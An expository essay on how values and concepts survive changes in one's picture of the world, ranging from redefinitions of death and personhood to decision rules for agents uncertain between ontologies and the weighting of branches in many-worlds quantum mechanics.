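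### Changing a concept on purpose

Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts *conceptual engineering*. In 1950, Rudolf Carnap described one version, *explication*, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one. He asked that the new concept be exact, similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating many general laws. Among concepts that do well on these criteria, he preferred the simplest.

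Carnap's example is "fish". The word once covered whales, because they live in the sea. Zoologists found they could say much more about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, so they adopted a concept that left whales out. The new concept was better for zoology, but Carnap did not think the older usage had been an error, and people with other purposes could reasonably prefer it. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil under an inspection law. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the law covered whale oil.

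In a 2000 paper, Sally Haslanger began by asking what people need the concepts of gender and race for, and which versions would serve legitimate aims. Because she wanted to expose injustice, she defined women partly by their subordinate social position. By this definition, someone who is not subordinated is not a woman, whatever their body is like. Many critics replied that she was no longer talking about women.

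P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one, changes the subject. He compared it to handing a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Defenders of conceptual engineering often answer that the subject stays the same as long as the new concept serves the old one's function. This answer works well for concepts with one function, but many of the concepts people care about have several.

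### Redefining death

For most of history, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity stopped within minutes of one another, so nobody had to decide which one marked death. By the 1960s, hospitals had patients whose brains had permanently stopped working but whose hearts kept beating because a mechanical ventilator supplied them with oxygen.

In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed to treat patients on ventilators as dead if they were unresponsive even to pain, made no attempt to breathe during three minutes off the ventilator, and showed no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors had to rule out hypothermia and sedative drugs, and repeat the tests at least 24 hours later.

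The committee openly gave two reasons for changing the definition. Patients with no hope of recovery burdened their families and hospitals short of beds, and the old definition caused controversy about obtaining organs for transplant. Surgeons had performed the first human heart transplant only eight months earlier. Doctors had long used the word "dead" to decide when they could stop treatment and when removing a heart was not killing, and the committee chose the criterion that would let them keep using the word for both decisions.

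Patients who met the tests did not recover, but this medical fact did not establish that they were dead. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued at the time that doctors could switch off the ventilator and let such a patient die without first declaring the patient dead. His proposal was consistent with the same facts and would have solved the problem of hopeless treatment, but it would not have supplied beating hearts for transplant.

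Others have proposed going further and counting people as dead once they have permanently lost consciousness, on the ground that the person has gone. The three criteria agree about ordinary deaths and disagree about the cases that ventilators and intensive care created:

| Patient | Heartbeat criterion | Whole-brain criterion | Consciousness criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and brain have stopped for good | Dead | Dead | Dead |
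| Brain has stopped for good, heart beats on a ventilator | Alive | Dead | Dead |
| Permanently unconscious, breathing unaided | Alive | Alive | Dead |

No legal system has adopted the consciousness criterion in the last column, though it may persuade someone who values a human life for its experiences. People also use the concept of death to decide when to hold a funeral, and hardly anyone would bury a body that was still breathing. The whole-brain criterion is a compromise that lets a single definition of death serve most of its old purposes.

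In 1981 a US presidential commission argued that a person whose whole brain has irreversibly stopped working is dead, because the brain coordinates the body and without it the body is only a collection of organs, not an organism. The commission backed a model law under which a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain" have irreversibly stopped. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon published a review of about 175 patients whose bodies had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, one of them for more than fourteen years. Such bodies can heal wounds and fight infections, which looks very much like coordination. In 2008 a later presidential council accepted that the body can stay coordinated without a working brain, but most of its members kept the brain criterion. They argued instead that an organism must be driven to act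 on its surroundings, for instance by breathing.

The conclusion survived the failure of its justification, so it probably depended on something else, presumably the practices that doctors, courts and transplant programmes had by then built around the criterion.

People still disagree about whether brain death is death. California doctors declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead in December 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law does not impose the brain criterion on people who reject it for religious reasons, and she remained legally alive there until 2018. Some patients who meet the standard tests for brain death still regulate certain hormones through the hypothalamus, so their brains have not lost *all* functions. An effort to rewrite the American model law stalled in 2023 because the drafters could not agree.

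### When the discovery is about the mind

Throughout the dispute over death, people kept their reasons for caring about when someone has died. They wanted to protect the living, respect the dead and save patients who needed organs. Some theories of the mind directly threaten reasons of this kind.

Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that beliefs and desires may not exist. He claimed that everyday talk about them is a poor theory of behaviour. In his view, it explained little about sleep, memory or mental illness, had hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and did not fit what neuroscientists were finding. He expected a mature neuroscience to discard it, as chemists discarded phlogiston. The goal of respecting a patient's wishes would then seem to lose its basis, because wishes are part of the discarded theory.

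*Illusionism*, which Keith Frankish set out in 2016, is a view about conscious experience. People who examine their own pain seem to find a private, awful quality in it. Illusionists hold that the brain represents pain as having this quality, but that nothing has it. In 2019 François Kammerer described the problem this raises for ethics. Many people think suffering is bad because of how it feels, and they appear to lose that reason if illusionism is true. An illusionist can reply that the state the brain misrepresents as awful is still real and still bad. Kammerer doubts that this is enough. Once people accept that the awful quality is unreal, they need another reason to care much more about states the brain misrepresents in this way than about similar states it does not. In 2022 he argued that ethics should stop resting on sentience, which would remove the usual basis for deciding which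 animals matter morally.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit questioned the ordinary concept of the self. He imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, and neither has a better claim than the other. But he would have counted himself as surviving if only one half had survived, and he could not see why the survival of both halves should count as his death. Parfit concluded that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that there is no deeper fact about whether a future person is oneself.

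A changed view of personal identity unsettles several ordinary values. Parfit describes a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that, at twenty, he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. The old man may no longer deserve punishment if little connects him to the young one. The same question arises for prudence and promises, because in both we assume that the person who chose is the same one who later benefits or bears the burden.

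### Dai's argument

Each of these arguments challenges one concept, but Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* suggests that they are instances of a single problem. The basic objects in people's everyday model of the world are the self, other people and "dumb matter", and pain is in effect a label attached to a person. Being selfish is easy in this model because one object is marked as oneself. A model made of particles has no such marks, so anyone using it who wanted to be selfish would first need a detailed description of which particles they were.

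Dai doubts that people have ever carried out this translation. They keep the everyday model and the goals that go with it, and consult physics when they need a better prediction. That has worked well, but Dai expects it to fail if minds can one day be copied many times or merged into groups without clear boundaries. For example, giving everyone an equal vote would mean little if one voter could make a thousand copies of themselves.

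The most worrying part of Dai's argument is that there may be no principled way to translate people's values into a new model of the world, because evolution put their everyday model together piecemeal. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would accept only a principled translation. If there isn't one, Dai thinks despair might be a reasonable response.

Some readers denied that there was anything to explain. In a thread titled *When is a fetus or baby capable of feeling pain*, one held that the capacity develops gradually, and saw nobody in crisis over abortion or eating meat. That is good evidence that people cope, but not that they have a method, since two people can both be untroubled while giving opposite answers. Another reader thought Dai had the difficulty backwards. A translation has to give the right results in familiar situations, and a great many would, so the problem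 is having too many. This is probably right, but picking one of them is still arbitrary.

*Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. These examples may make the problem look easier than it is.

### Keeping what the parts make up

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could mourn because warmth is not a basic ingredient of physics, or they could conclude that warmth was always moving particles and that a hot bath contains as much of it as before. Yudkowsky recommends the second response as a default. If X turns out to consist of Y, people should start by feeling about Y as they felt about X.

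He also explains why mourning can seem appropriate. Human emotions respond to the brain's built-in picture of the world, and imagining small balls in motion does not produce a warm feeling. This limit of imagination does not make the bath any less warm. Nobody grieves on learning that a sock is only woven thread, because people can see how the thread makes the sock.

The argument depends on the difference between explaining a thing and explaining it away. Chemists explained water in terms of its molecules without denying that water exists, but they found nothing that phlogiston could be. Lewis similarly insisted in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that defining a theory's terms by means of others does not dispense with the things they name. Churchland and the illusionists claim that something people value does not exist, and Yudkowsky's default does not refute them. But Kitcher's treatment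 of Priestley suggests that even if they are right, much of what people were talking about may still exist. If neuroscientists gave up the word "desire", many past uses of it would still have referred to the state that makes a thirsty person look for water and ends when they drink.

Mark Johnston used the same distinction against Parfit. Parfit reasoned that if being the same person simply consists in facts about brains and psychology, then only those underlying facts can matter. Johnston objected that everything may consist in facts about particles, and no fact about a single particle matters to anyone. Parfit's reasoning would then imply that nothing matters, but something like a friendship can matter even if none of its atoms do, so the reasoning must be wrong.

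Wilfrid Sellars had offered a more radical defence in 1962. He contrasted the *scientific image* of the world with the *manifest image*, in which people see themselves as persons who think and act for reasons. He argued that to call someone a person is to include them in a community with shared intentions, rights and duties. Science cannot refute this, because calling someone a person does not compete with a description of what a human body contains. The concept of a person has to be added to the scientific image. Sellars's view explains why physics has undermined morality so little, but it gives less guidance about who belongs in the community.

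Parfit was glad to lose his belief in a deep self. He wrote that holding it had been like living in a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his mind. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and about his death, and more concerned about other people. By his account, the discovery changed his values in a way he welcomed, so preserving every value cannot be the only test of a good outcome.

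In 2018 Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues published a survey of several groups, including Tibetan Buddhist monastics, whose tradition teaches that there is no lasting self. The monastics accepted this teaching, yet they were more afraid of death than any other group and less willing to give up some of their own life so that a stranger could live longer. The survey cannot show that the teaching caused the fear, but it does show that people can reject the idea of a lasting self and still value that self as much as anyone does.

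### Where the facts stop

Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone who stops caring about warmth altogether is consistent, and so is someone who values moving particles. A confused person who wants only to be consistent therefore has no reason to prefer either. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuition that it would be strange to end up valuing nothing. Most people will agree, but in relying on this intuition he concedes a good part of Dai's point, because he replaces a principle with a judgement.

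People who share that intuition can act on it in more than one way. Arbital gives the example of someone who believed heat was a fluid called caloric and came to value the fluid. If they looked for the closest thing to caloric in modern physics, they might end up absurdly valuing electricity. It makes more sense to go back to their original liking for warmth and start again from there. Someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands and then loses their faith can do the same. Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who keeps helping the poor out of common decency fits this pattern.

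Going back to raw feelings to rebuild values can also discard too much. The Christian belief that God created souls equal helped turn people against slavery, and few who have given up that belief want to reconsider slavery from their raw feelings. Arbital lists several rules for deciding which moral theories to keep after the facts behind them change, but does not choose among the rules.

As with carbon-14, applying a value to an object's parts also settles new cases. Democritus held that sweetness, bitterness and colour exist by convention, and that only atoms and the void are real. People can still exist on this view if they are atoms arranged in a certain way, but then the arrangement has to be specified, and other animals share some of it. Chimpanzees plan, use tools and appear to feel for one another, though they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and no language with human grammar.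 If a person is anything that can plan and feel for others, chimpanzees are probably persons and newborn babies may not be. Requiring language would exclude chimpanzees, along with babies and some people who have had strokes.

People who used the word "person" for whole human beings did not have to choose between these definitions. Better neuroscience will not settle the choice, since people who agree about every detail of a chimpanzee's brain can still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to treat a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Babies cannot bear them either, but the court reasoned that human beings collectively can. The court did not dispute what Tommy's lawyers said he could do, but it chose the definition that included every human being.

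The court's choice resembles those physicians made about death and physicists about mass. In each case, people kept the old concept where its parts still went together and otherwise chose the version that served the purposes they cared about most. The facts ruled out some options, such as valuing phlogiston, but rarely left only one.

People today judge whether their values survived the scientific revolutions by the values they inherited afterward, so it is only weak reassurance that most of them think their values survived well. Arbital notes that the ancient Greeks might have recoiled at how little later generations would think of a glorious death in battle.

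## Choosing actions when unsure which ontology is right

Scientific revolutions take years, and people have to act before they are over. A physician in the 1780s might have thought that oxygen was probably real and phlogiston possibly real, and still had patients to treat. Expected utility theory suggests an obvious rule for such cases. The agent works out how good each action would be under each ontology and weights the results by the probability that the ontology is right:

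EU(a) = Σᵢ P(Oᵢ) · EUᵢ(a)

Here EUᵢ(a) is the expected utility of action a if ontology Oᵢ is correct. The rule needs a utility function for every ontology the agent takes seriously, and these functions must all measure utility in the same unit.

### When the likely ontology has no utility function

Suppose the heating controller is 99.9% sure of quantum mechanics and gives classical physics the remaining 0.1%. It can use an old heater, or a new one whose parts work only because of quantum effects. Its utility is minus the number of degrees between the room and the target. If the programmers have translated this goal into quantum terms, the choice is easy:

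| | Quantum mechanics (99.9%) | Classical physics (0.1%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old heater | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| New heater | 0 | −5 | −0.005 |

Now suppose nobody translated the goal, and the program gives every quantum state a default utility of zero. The old heater scores 0.001 × (−1) = −0.001, and the new one scores 0.001 × (−5) = −0.005. The controller picks the old heater, just as it would if it gave quantum mechanics zero probability. AIXI-atomic, whose utility function counted only fundamental atoms, had the same fault, whatever the default value.

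Acting on the less likely ontology is sometimes reasonable. Someone who thinks life is almost certainly meaningless loses nothing by acting on the small chance that it isn't. But this reasoning assumes that the likely ontology contains nothing worth caring about, and the controller's values are zero only because nobody filled them in. A program that stored "undefined" instead of zero could at least stop and report the problem.

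The programmers could also fill in the values beforehand by translating one utility function into every other ontology, as de Blanc planned. He expected the agent to assign probabilities to many ontologies. The programmers might describe these as a family with adjustable parameters, such as corridors of every length.

This also provides a common scale, because each translated utility is an average of the original ones and so stays within their range. However, the family has to include something close to the truth, and it might not include a corridor with a side door. A poor translation can also bring back the first problem. If φ matches every new state to nearly the same mixture of old states, the translated utilities will be nearly equal, and that ontology will have little influence on the agent's choices no matter how probable it is.

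### Putting utilities on one scale

Multiplying every utility in one ontology by a positive number changes none of the agent's choices under that ontology alone, but it can change all of them when the agent is unsure which ontology is right. If the controller's classical utilities were 10,000 times larger, the old heater would score about −11 and the new one −50, so the 0.1% possibility would again determine the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a similar problem in ethics, where unlikely moral considerations with very high stakes can dominate a decision.

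William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord's book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) deals with people who are unsure which moral theory is right. When theories have no common scale, it favours rescaling them so that their values have equal variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. A simpler method gives each theory the same distance between its best and worst options. Either method could be applied to ontologies, but they can disagree:

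| Option | Utility under ontology 1 (48%) | Utility under ontology 2 (52%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

Both columns already run from 0 to 1, so the simpler method leaves them unchanged, and B beats A by 0.52 to 0.48. The columns' variances are 0.1875 and 0.25. Setting both variances to 1 multiplies the first column by about 2.31 and the second by 2, and A then beats B by 1.11 to 1.04. If D is removed, the variances are equal and B wins under both methods. When variances are equalised, the choice between A and B therefore depends on whether D is available, even though D is worthless in both ontologies.

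An agent could avoid this by measuring variance over every conceivable option, but which options are conceivable depends on the ontology, and one option in the old model may become ten in a more detailed one. Rescaling also can't help with an ontology in which every state has the same utility, since there are no differences to enlarge. If the utilities are nearly equal, rescaling may enlarge differences that are only translation errors.

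### One fixed description for every hypothesis

Kosoy defines the reward r only once, on an *ontological model* that the designers write in terms of the things they care about, such as warm and cold rooms. Each hypothesis about the world can have its own detailed states, but it must come with a map f from those states to states in the ontological model. The reward of a detailed state s is then r(f(s)). The agent learns physics by shifting probability between hypotheses, while the ontological model never changes.

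This model must be loose enough to fit many kinds of physics. Kosoy builds it with *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that uses sets of probabilities where ordinary decision theory uses single ones. For example, the model might specify only that switching on the heater warms a cold room with a probability between 0.5 and 1. A classical hypothesis that gives 0.9 and a quantum one that gives 0.95 both fit, but one that gives 0.2 does not. When the agent knows only the range, it plans for the worst probability in it, here 0.5.

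Demski worried that this would make an agent too cautious. People who reasoned this way from everyday physics might fear that any experiment under unusual conditions could destroy the world. Kosoy replied that the agent would not be completely uncertain about the microscopic details, because its hypotheses can be much more precise than the ontological model. Demski accepted this reply.

The controller would now have a proper reward under quantum mechanics, so the 99.9% problem would not arise. But two hypotheses can share the same physics and use different maps. For the sealed box, one hypothesis could map state a to heads and another could map it to tails, and no observation would favour either. If the agent considers them equally likely, it will be indifferent between turning the box over and leaving it alone. That is better than confidently turning the coin the wrong way up, but it doesn't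 give the owner what they want. Carbon-14 raises the same difficulty, since the agent's initial probabilities for the two maps would determine how much it values diamond made from carbon-14. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can be guaranteed to learn when hypotheses are indistinguishable.

Someone also has to write the ontological model. Kosoy agreed that this would be very hard for human values and argued only that such a model exists. Demski doubted that it does, giving the example of a person who wants beautiful things to exist whether or not anyone sees them. It is unclear what kinds of object this preference is about, and Kosoy thought it was too ill-defined to formalise.

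### Preferences without a list of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against starting from complete physical descriptions of the universe. If utility is a function of such descriptions, it has to be defined so that beauty or consciousness can be identified from arrangements of quarks. Demski prefers a theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities directly to events, such as "the room is warm". An event can always be described in more detail, so the agent never needs a list of fully specified worlds, and events about tables are as basic as events about quarks.

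The utilities of different events must fit together. If X and Y cannot both happen, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X) · U(X) + P(Y) · U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose that "the room is warm" has a utility of 1 and a probability of 0.5. The controller then learns to distinguish humid warmth, with probability 0.3, from dry warmth, with probability 0.2. If the utility of "warm" stays the same, the average of the two new utilities, weighted by their probabilities, must be 1. They could both be 1, or humid warmth could have a utility of 0 and dry warmth 2.5. This constraint rules out many ways of extending the old preferences but doesn't determine which of the rest to use.

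Kosoy thought the theory only hinted at a solution, because it does not specify the language in which the agent describes events or how utilities should change as the agent learns. In her view, utility functions are not the problem as long as they are defined over the things people care about instead of microscopic physics.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) argues that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory has another advantage over its main rival because it does not force an agent to consider events the agent believes are impossible. An agent that had completely rejected phlogiston would therefore not need preferences about it.

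A person's preferences can have gaps even in familiar situations. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* argues that people's apparent utility function is undefined for some states of their everyday model of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in allowing such gaps, provided that someone could fill them without contradiction. An agent with gaps can be rational, but it needs a rule for acting when its preferences don't settle a decision.

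### Acting on the worst case

One cautious rule is to score each action under every candidate utility function and choose the action whose lowest score is highest. Economists have studied similar rules for people who cannot settle on one probability distribution. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) compares two of them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's theory evaluates each option by its lowest expected utility, so it can rank any two options. In Truman Bewley's theory, one option is better than another only if it is better under every probability distribution the person considers, and otherwise they keep to the status quo.

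When the candidates differ in their utilities, Bewley's approach has the advantage of not needing a common scale, because the agent only has to check whether every candidate ranks the new option higher. The worst-case rule needs one because it compares one candidate's score with another's.

Both rules can keep the agent from acting. Suppose a plan scores 100 on one candidate and −1 on another, while doing nothing scores 0 on both. Under either rule, the agent does nothing, however unlikely the second candidate is. The problem gets worse as the agent considers more candidates. If a plan independently had a 5% chance of scoring lower than doing nothing on each of fifty candidates, only about 8% of plans would pass. Doing nothing may not be safe either, since a controller that waits on a freezing night for a plan that passes on every candidate may let the pipes burst. Asking a person can resolve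 this when someone is available and understands the choice.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

None of these rules covers an ontology that the agent has not yet imagined. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for changing probabilities when a new possibility occurs to someone. The ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same:

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

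Under reverse Bayesianism, an agent that discovers a new possibility should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Suppose a scientist gives one theory 60% and its only rival 40%, then thinks of a third theory and gives it 50%. The scientist should reduce the other two to 30% and 20%. As Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities. In this case, it does not tell the scientist what probability to give the third theory.

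Learning of a new possibility may also give an agent evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), give the example of physicists who had never heard of special relativity. Once Einstein explained it, they had good reason to become more confident that everyone measures the same speed of light, relative to the hypothesis that the measured speed depends on the observer's motion. Steele and Stefánsson reject the idea that the physicists first became aware of the theory, with the ratios between their old probabilities unchanged, and then revised their beliefs in a separate step, because nothing new happens between the two steps to justify the revision.

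A pair of examples in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) creates a deeper problem. You are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a live-in landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely but move some probability from each to the other tenant, which raises the chance that the singer is a tenant above a half.

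In the other example, somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you assume that the tails side shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Your probability for heads should stay at a half, and any probability you give to Stonehenge should come only from the lion. The old beliefs have the same structure in both cases, with "landlord" corresponding to heads, "tenant" to tails and "Bob" to the lion, yet the right answers differ. Mahtani concludes that the answer depends on attitudes people already had to the new possibility before they consciously considered it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that a theory must explain how the set of possibilities changes before it can explain how to spread probability over them.

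De Blanc hoped to derive φ from the two models' structure alone. Mahtani's examples suggest structure may not be enough even for beliefs, which later evidence can correct.

Most of this research assumes that the discovery does not change an agent's existing preferences. Karni and Vierø's theory includes an axiom that a person's ranking of lotteries (gambles with known odds) does not depend on which actions they are considering. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), work on games between players with limited awareness implicitly makes the same assumption. The philosopher Richard Bradley recommends keeping earlier preferences when new possibilities are incompatible with the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, take an agent's basic values as given.

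Keeping an old ranking of options after a discovery is sensible for someone who learns that a cinema also shows dramas. It is less sensible for a doctor who ranked treatments by total cholesterol and then learns that there are two kinds with opposite effects. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that once seemed possible, as happened with phlogiston, but they describe how beliefs change, not what someone who valued those states should want instead.

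An agent could prepare for surprises by assigning a probability and a utility to "something I haven't thought of". Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to assign utilities to consequences that people cannot yet describe. But if the utility is the same whatever the agent does, the reserved probability has no effect on its choices. For the reserved probability to affect its choices, the agent needs some idea of which actions would leave it better placed after a surprise. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can often predict that they will become aware of new possibilities, even though they can't predict which ones. For example, a conservationist who expects unforeseen side effects has a reason to prefer pulling up weeds by hand to releasing a foreign moth that nobody could recapture.

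### How quickly to abandon a model

An agent also has to decide how much contrary evidence it needs before changing models. Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, study cases in which the relationships in the world change without warning. They call a statistical method *consistent* if it converges on the truth when the world stays the same, and *diligent* if, after a change, it has some chance of finding the new truth within a fixed amount of data, however much old data it has seen.

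Suppose a sensor's readings average 20 for a million readings and then 23. After a hundred more readings, the average of all the data is still 20.0003. The average of the last hundred readings is already about 23, but if nothing had changed, it would never have settled on the exact value. Kummerfeld and Danks prove that no statistical method can be both consistent (settling on the right answer if nothing changes) and diligent (responding quickly to a change, however much data came before it), except in special cases where the possible models are so different that some data would reveal a change with certainty.

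The theorem concerns changes in the world, not new concepts or values, but an agent that relies on a translation map faces a similar choice about how quickly to react. An agent that reacts slowly may pursue its goal through a map that no longer works, while one that reacts quickly will sometimes replace a good model because of chance fluctuations, and each replacement risks translating its goal badly.

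Kummerfeld and Danks's main example is the Canadian cod fishery. Scientists estimated the number of fish from how much fishermen caught for a given effort, assuming a fixed relationship between the two. After 1974, better equipment and denser shoals made the remaining cod easier to catch, so the estimates stayed high while the population fell. Two scientific surveys indicated far fewer fish. The scientists did not know how to reconcile the figures, so they averaged them. The average was still much too high, and the fishery collapsed in 1992.

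## Preferences in a branching universe: Everettian quantum mechanics

The cod scientists could check their model against the number of fish, but physicists have almost no way to test the main interpretations of quantum mechanics against each other, because they predict the same results for nearly every experiment anyone can perform. Yet one of them, the *many-worlds interpretation*, contradicts an assumption people make whenever they take a risk, that only one of the possible outcomes will happen.

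### Branches and weights

A quantum state can combine several possibilities. An electron, for example, can be in a *superposition* of "spin up" and "spin down", each with a number called an amplitude. Anyone who measures the spin sees only one result. The *Born rule* gives the probability of each result as the square of the size of its amplitude. Adlam and Barandes (2026) note in *Against Many Worlds* that experiments have confirmed the rule's predictions many times, in some cases to 13 decimal places.

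Textbooks usually add that a measurement makes the state collapse to the observed result. In the mid-1950s Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse. Without it, the measuring device and the person reading it join the superposition, so one part of the state contains a person who sees "up" and another contains a person who sees "down". Through a process called *decoherence*, these parts, or *branches*, almost entirely stop affecting each other, and each looks like an ordinary world from the inside. The *weight* of a branch is the square of the size of its amplitude, and the weights of all the branches add up to 1.

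All the branches are equally real. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) explains that a measurement has no single actual outcome. "The result was up" is true only relative to a branch, much as "it is raining here" is true only relative to a place.

This makes the interpretation a good test of how values survive a change of ontology. Someone who converts to it keeps the same equations and expects the same instrument readings. But their preferences were about which of the possible outcomes would happen, and they now believe that all of them do.

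De Blanc's idea of matching predictions suggests an easy translation. The old model gives each outcome i a probability, and the new one gives the branches with that outcome a total weight wᵢ. If φ turns weights into probabilities, the utility of the whole state ψ after a measurement is

U′(ψ) = Σ wᵢ · U(i)

An agent with this utility function makes the same bets as before. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent has to adopt it.

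### Weighing or counting

Suppose a measurement has two results, with weights 0.1 and 0.9. Bet A yields 10 units of utility on the first result, and bet B yields 2 on the second.

| | Branch of weight 0.1 | Branch of weight 0.9 | Value by weight | Value counting branches equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Bet B | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |

Counting branches gives unstable values, though it has some appeal because the person in the lighter branch is just as real and cannot feel that the branch is light. Suppose that, only in the branch with the second result, a machine makes another measurement with nine equally weighted results, which everyone ignores. There are now ten branches, and bet B pays in nine of them, so counting gives A a value of 1 and B a value of 1.8. If the machine runs after the first result instead, A is worth 9 and B only 0.2. The machine doesn't change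 anyone's winnings, but an agent who counts branches would want it to run after whichever result wins the agent's bet.

The trouble arises even without such machines, because branching goes on continuously and the number of branches depends on how finely one describes them. Wallace (2009) concludes in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* that there is no such thing as the number of branches, so nobody could follow a rule that relied on it.

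Some philosophers still defend counting branches. In *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022), Simon Saunders proposes counting branches of equal amplitude, which gives the same answers as the Born rule. Bet B would then pay in nine branches for every one in which A pays. But this method requires using the amplitudes to choose the branches. In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Khawaja defends a form of counting that conflicts with the Born rule, and denies that vagueness about the number of branches makes it incoherent.

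*The Born Rule as the Unique Refinement-Stable Induced Weight* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the squared amplitude is the only weighting that stays stable as the description gets finer. This is a good reason to weight branches by squared amplitude instead of counting them, if one wants a stable measure. The paper deliberately leaves out rational choice, so it does not establish that anyone should care about branches in proportion to that measure.

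### The argument from rational choice

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), the physicist David Deutsch set out to prove that the weights must guide a rational agent's decisions. His agent accepts quantum theory without the Born rule, along with the parts of decision theory that don't mention probability. Deutsch argued that this agent will necessarily act as if the Born rule were true. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, turned the argument into a formal proof and developed it further in a 2012 book.

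Apart from the requirement that preferences be transitive, three of Wallace's axioms do most of the work:

- *Diachronic consistency*: if the agent's future self in every branch will prefer one course of action to another, the agent prefers it now.
- *Branching indifference*: the agent doesn't mind extra branching that leaves everyone's rewards the same.
- *State supervenience*: the agent's preferences between acts depend only on the physical states the acts produce.

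Wallace also assumes that very small changes to two acts never reverse a preference between them, and that agents can perform a wide range of acts, including erasing the record of a measurement.

The proof begins with a spin measurement whose two results, "up" and "down", have equal weight. One act gives a prize on "up" and the other gives it on "down". After either act, the agent's future selves can erase the record of the spin and keep any prize. Branching indifference implies that they don't mind erasing it, and diachronic consistency then implies that the agent doesn't mind now. Once the record is erased, both acts lead to the same physical state, with a prize in branches that carry half the total weight. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two acts.

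Unequal weights reduce to this case. If the prize is in a branch of weight 2/3, a further measurement can split that branch into two of weight 1/3. The bet is then equivalent to one that wins in two of three equally weighted branches. Wallace uses steps like these to show that only the total weight of each reward matters.

To compare bets A and B, the agent also needs a scale for the payoffs. In Wallace's construction, 2 is worth a fifth of 10 if the agent is indifferent between getting 2 in every branch and getting 10 in branches of total weight 0.2 and nothing elsewhere. Bet B's payoff of 2 is then as good as 10 in a fifth, by weight, of the branch where B pays. B is therefore equivalent to 10 with a weight of 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18. A pays 10 with a weight of only 0.1, so the agent must choose B.

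This is a stronger result than ordinary decision theory provides. An agent in a single world can give a fair-looking coin a 99% probability of landing heads without breaking any of that theory's axioms. In Deutsch's argument, the state of the physical system fixes the probabilities, as *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle* (2020) points out.

Critics have mostly attacked the axioms. Jansson argues that an Everettian can't defend state supervenience as a requirement of rationality without already assuming something about probability. Mandolesi (2018) examines the proof's concepts and axioms in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, and denies that the proof shows it would be rational to decide by the Born rule.

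Adlam and Barandes make a broader objection. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, 43% is only a fraction, and it becomes a probability only when somebody picks a marble by a suitably random process. Nothing picks a branch, so they think branch weights cannot be probabilities. If they are right, Everettians have no grounds for expecting the statistics that experiments have always shown, and the interpretations would not agree about predictions. *Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) replies that an Everettian can simply add a probability law and test the whole theory against the records, as defenders of collapse theories do. This may save the predictions, but it means abandoning Deutsch's hope of deriving the law.

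### Caring about every future

Greaves (2004), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, accepts that an Everettian who knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about. Before a spin measurement, Alice knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another "down". She has the same reasons to care about each of them as anyone has to care about a single future self. The branch weights then measure how much she cares about each successor, and Greaves's interpretation became known as the *caring measure*.

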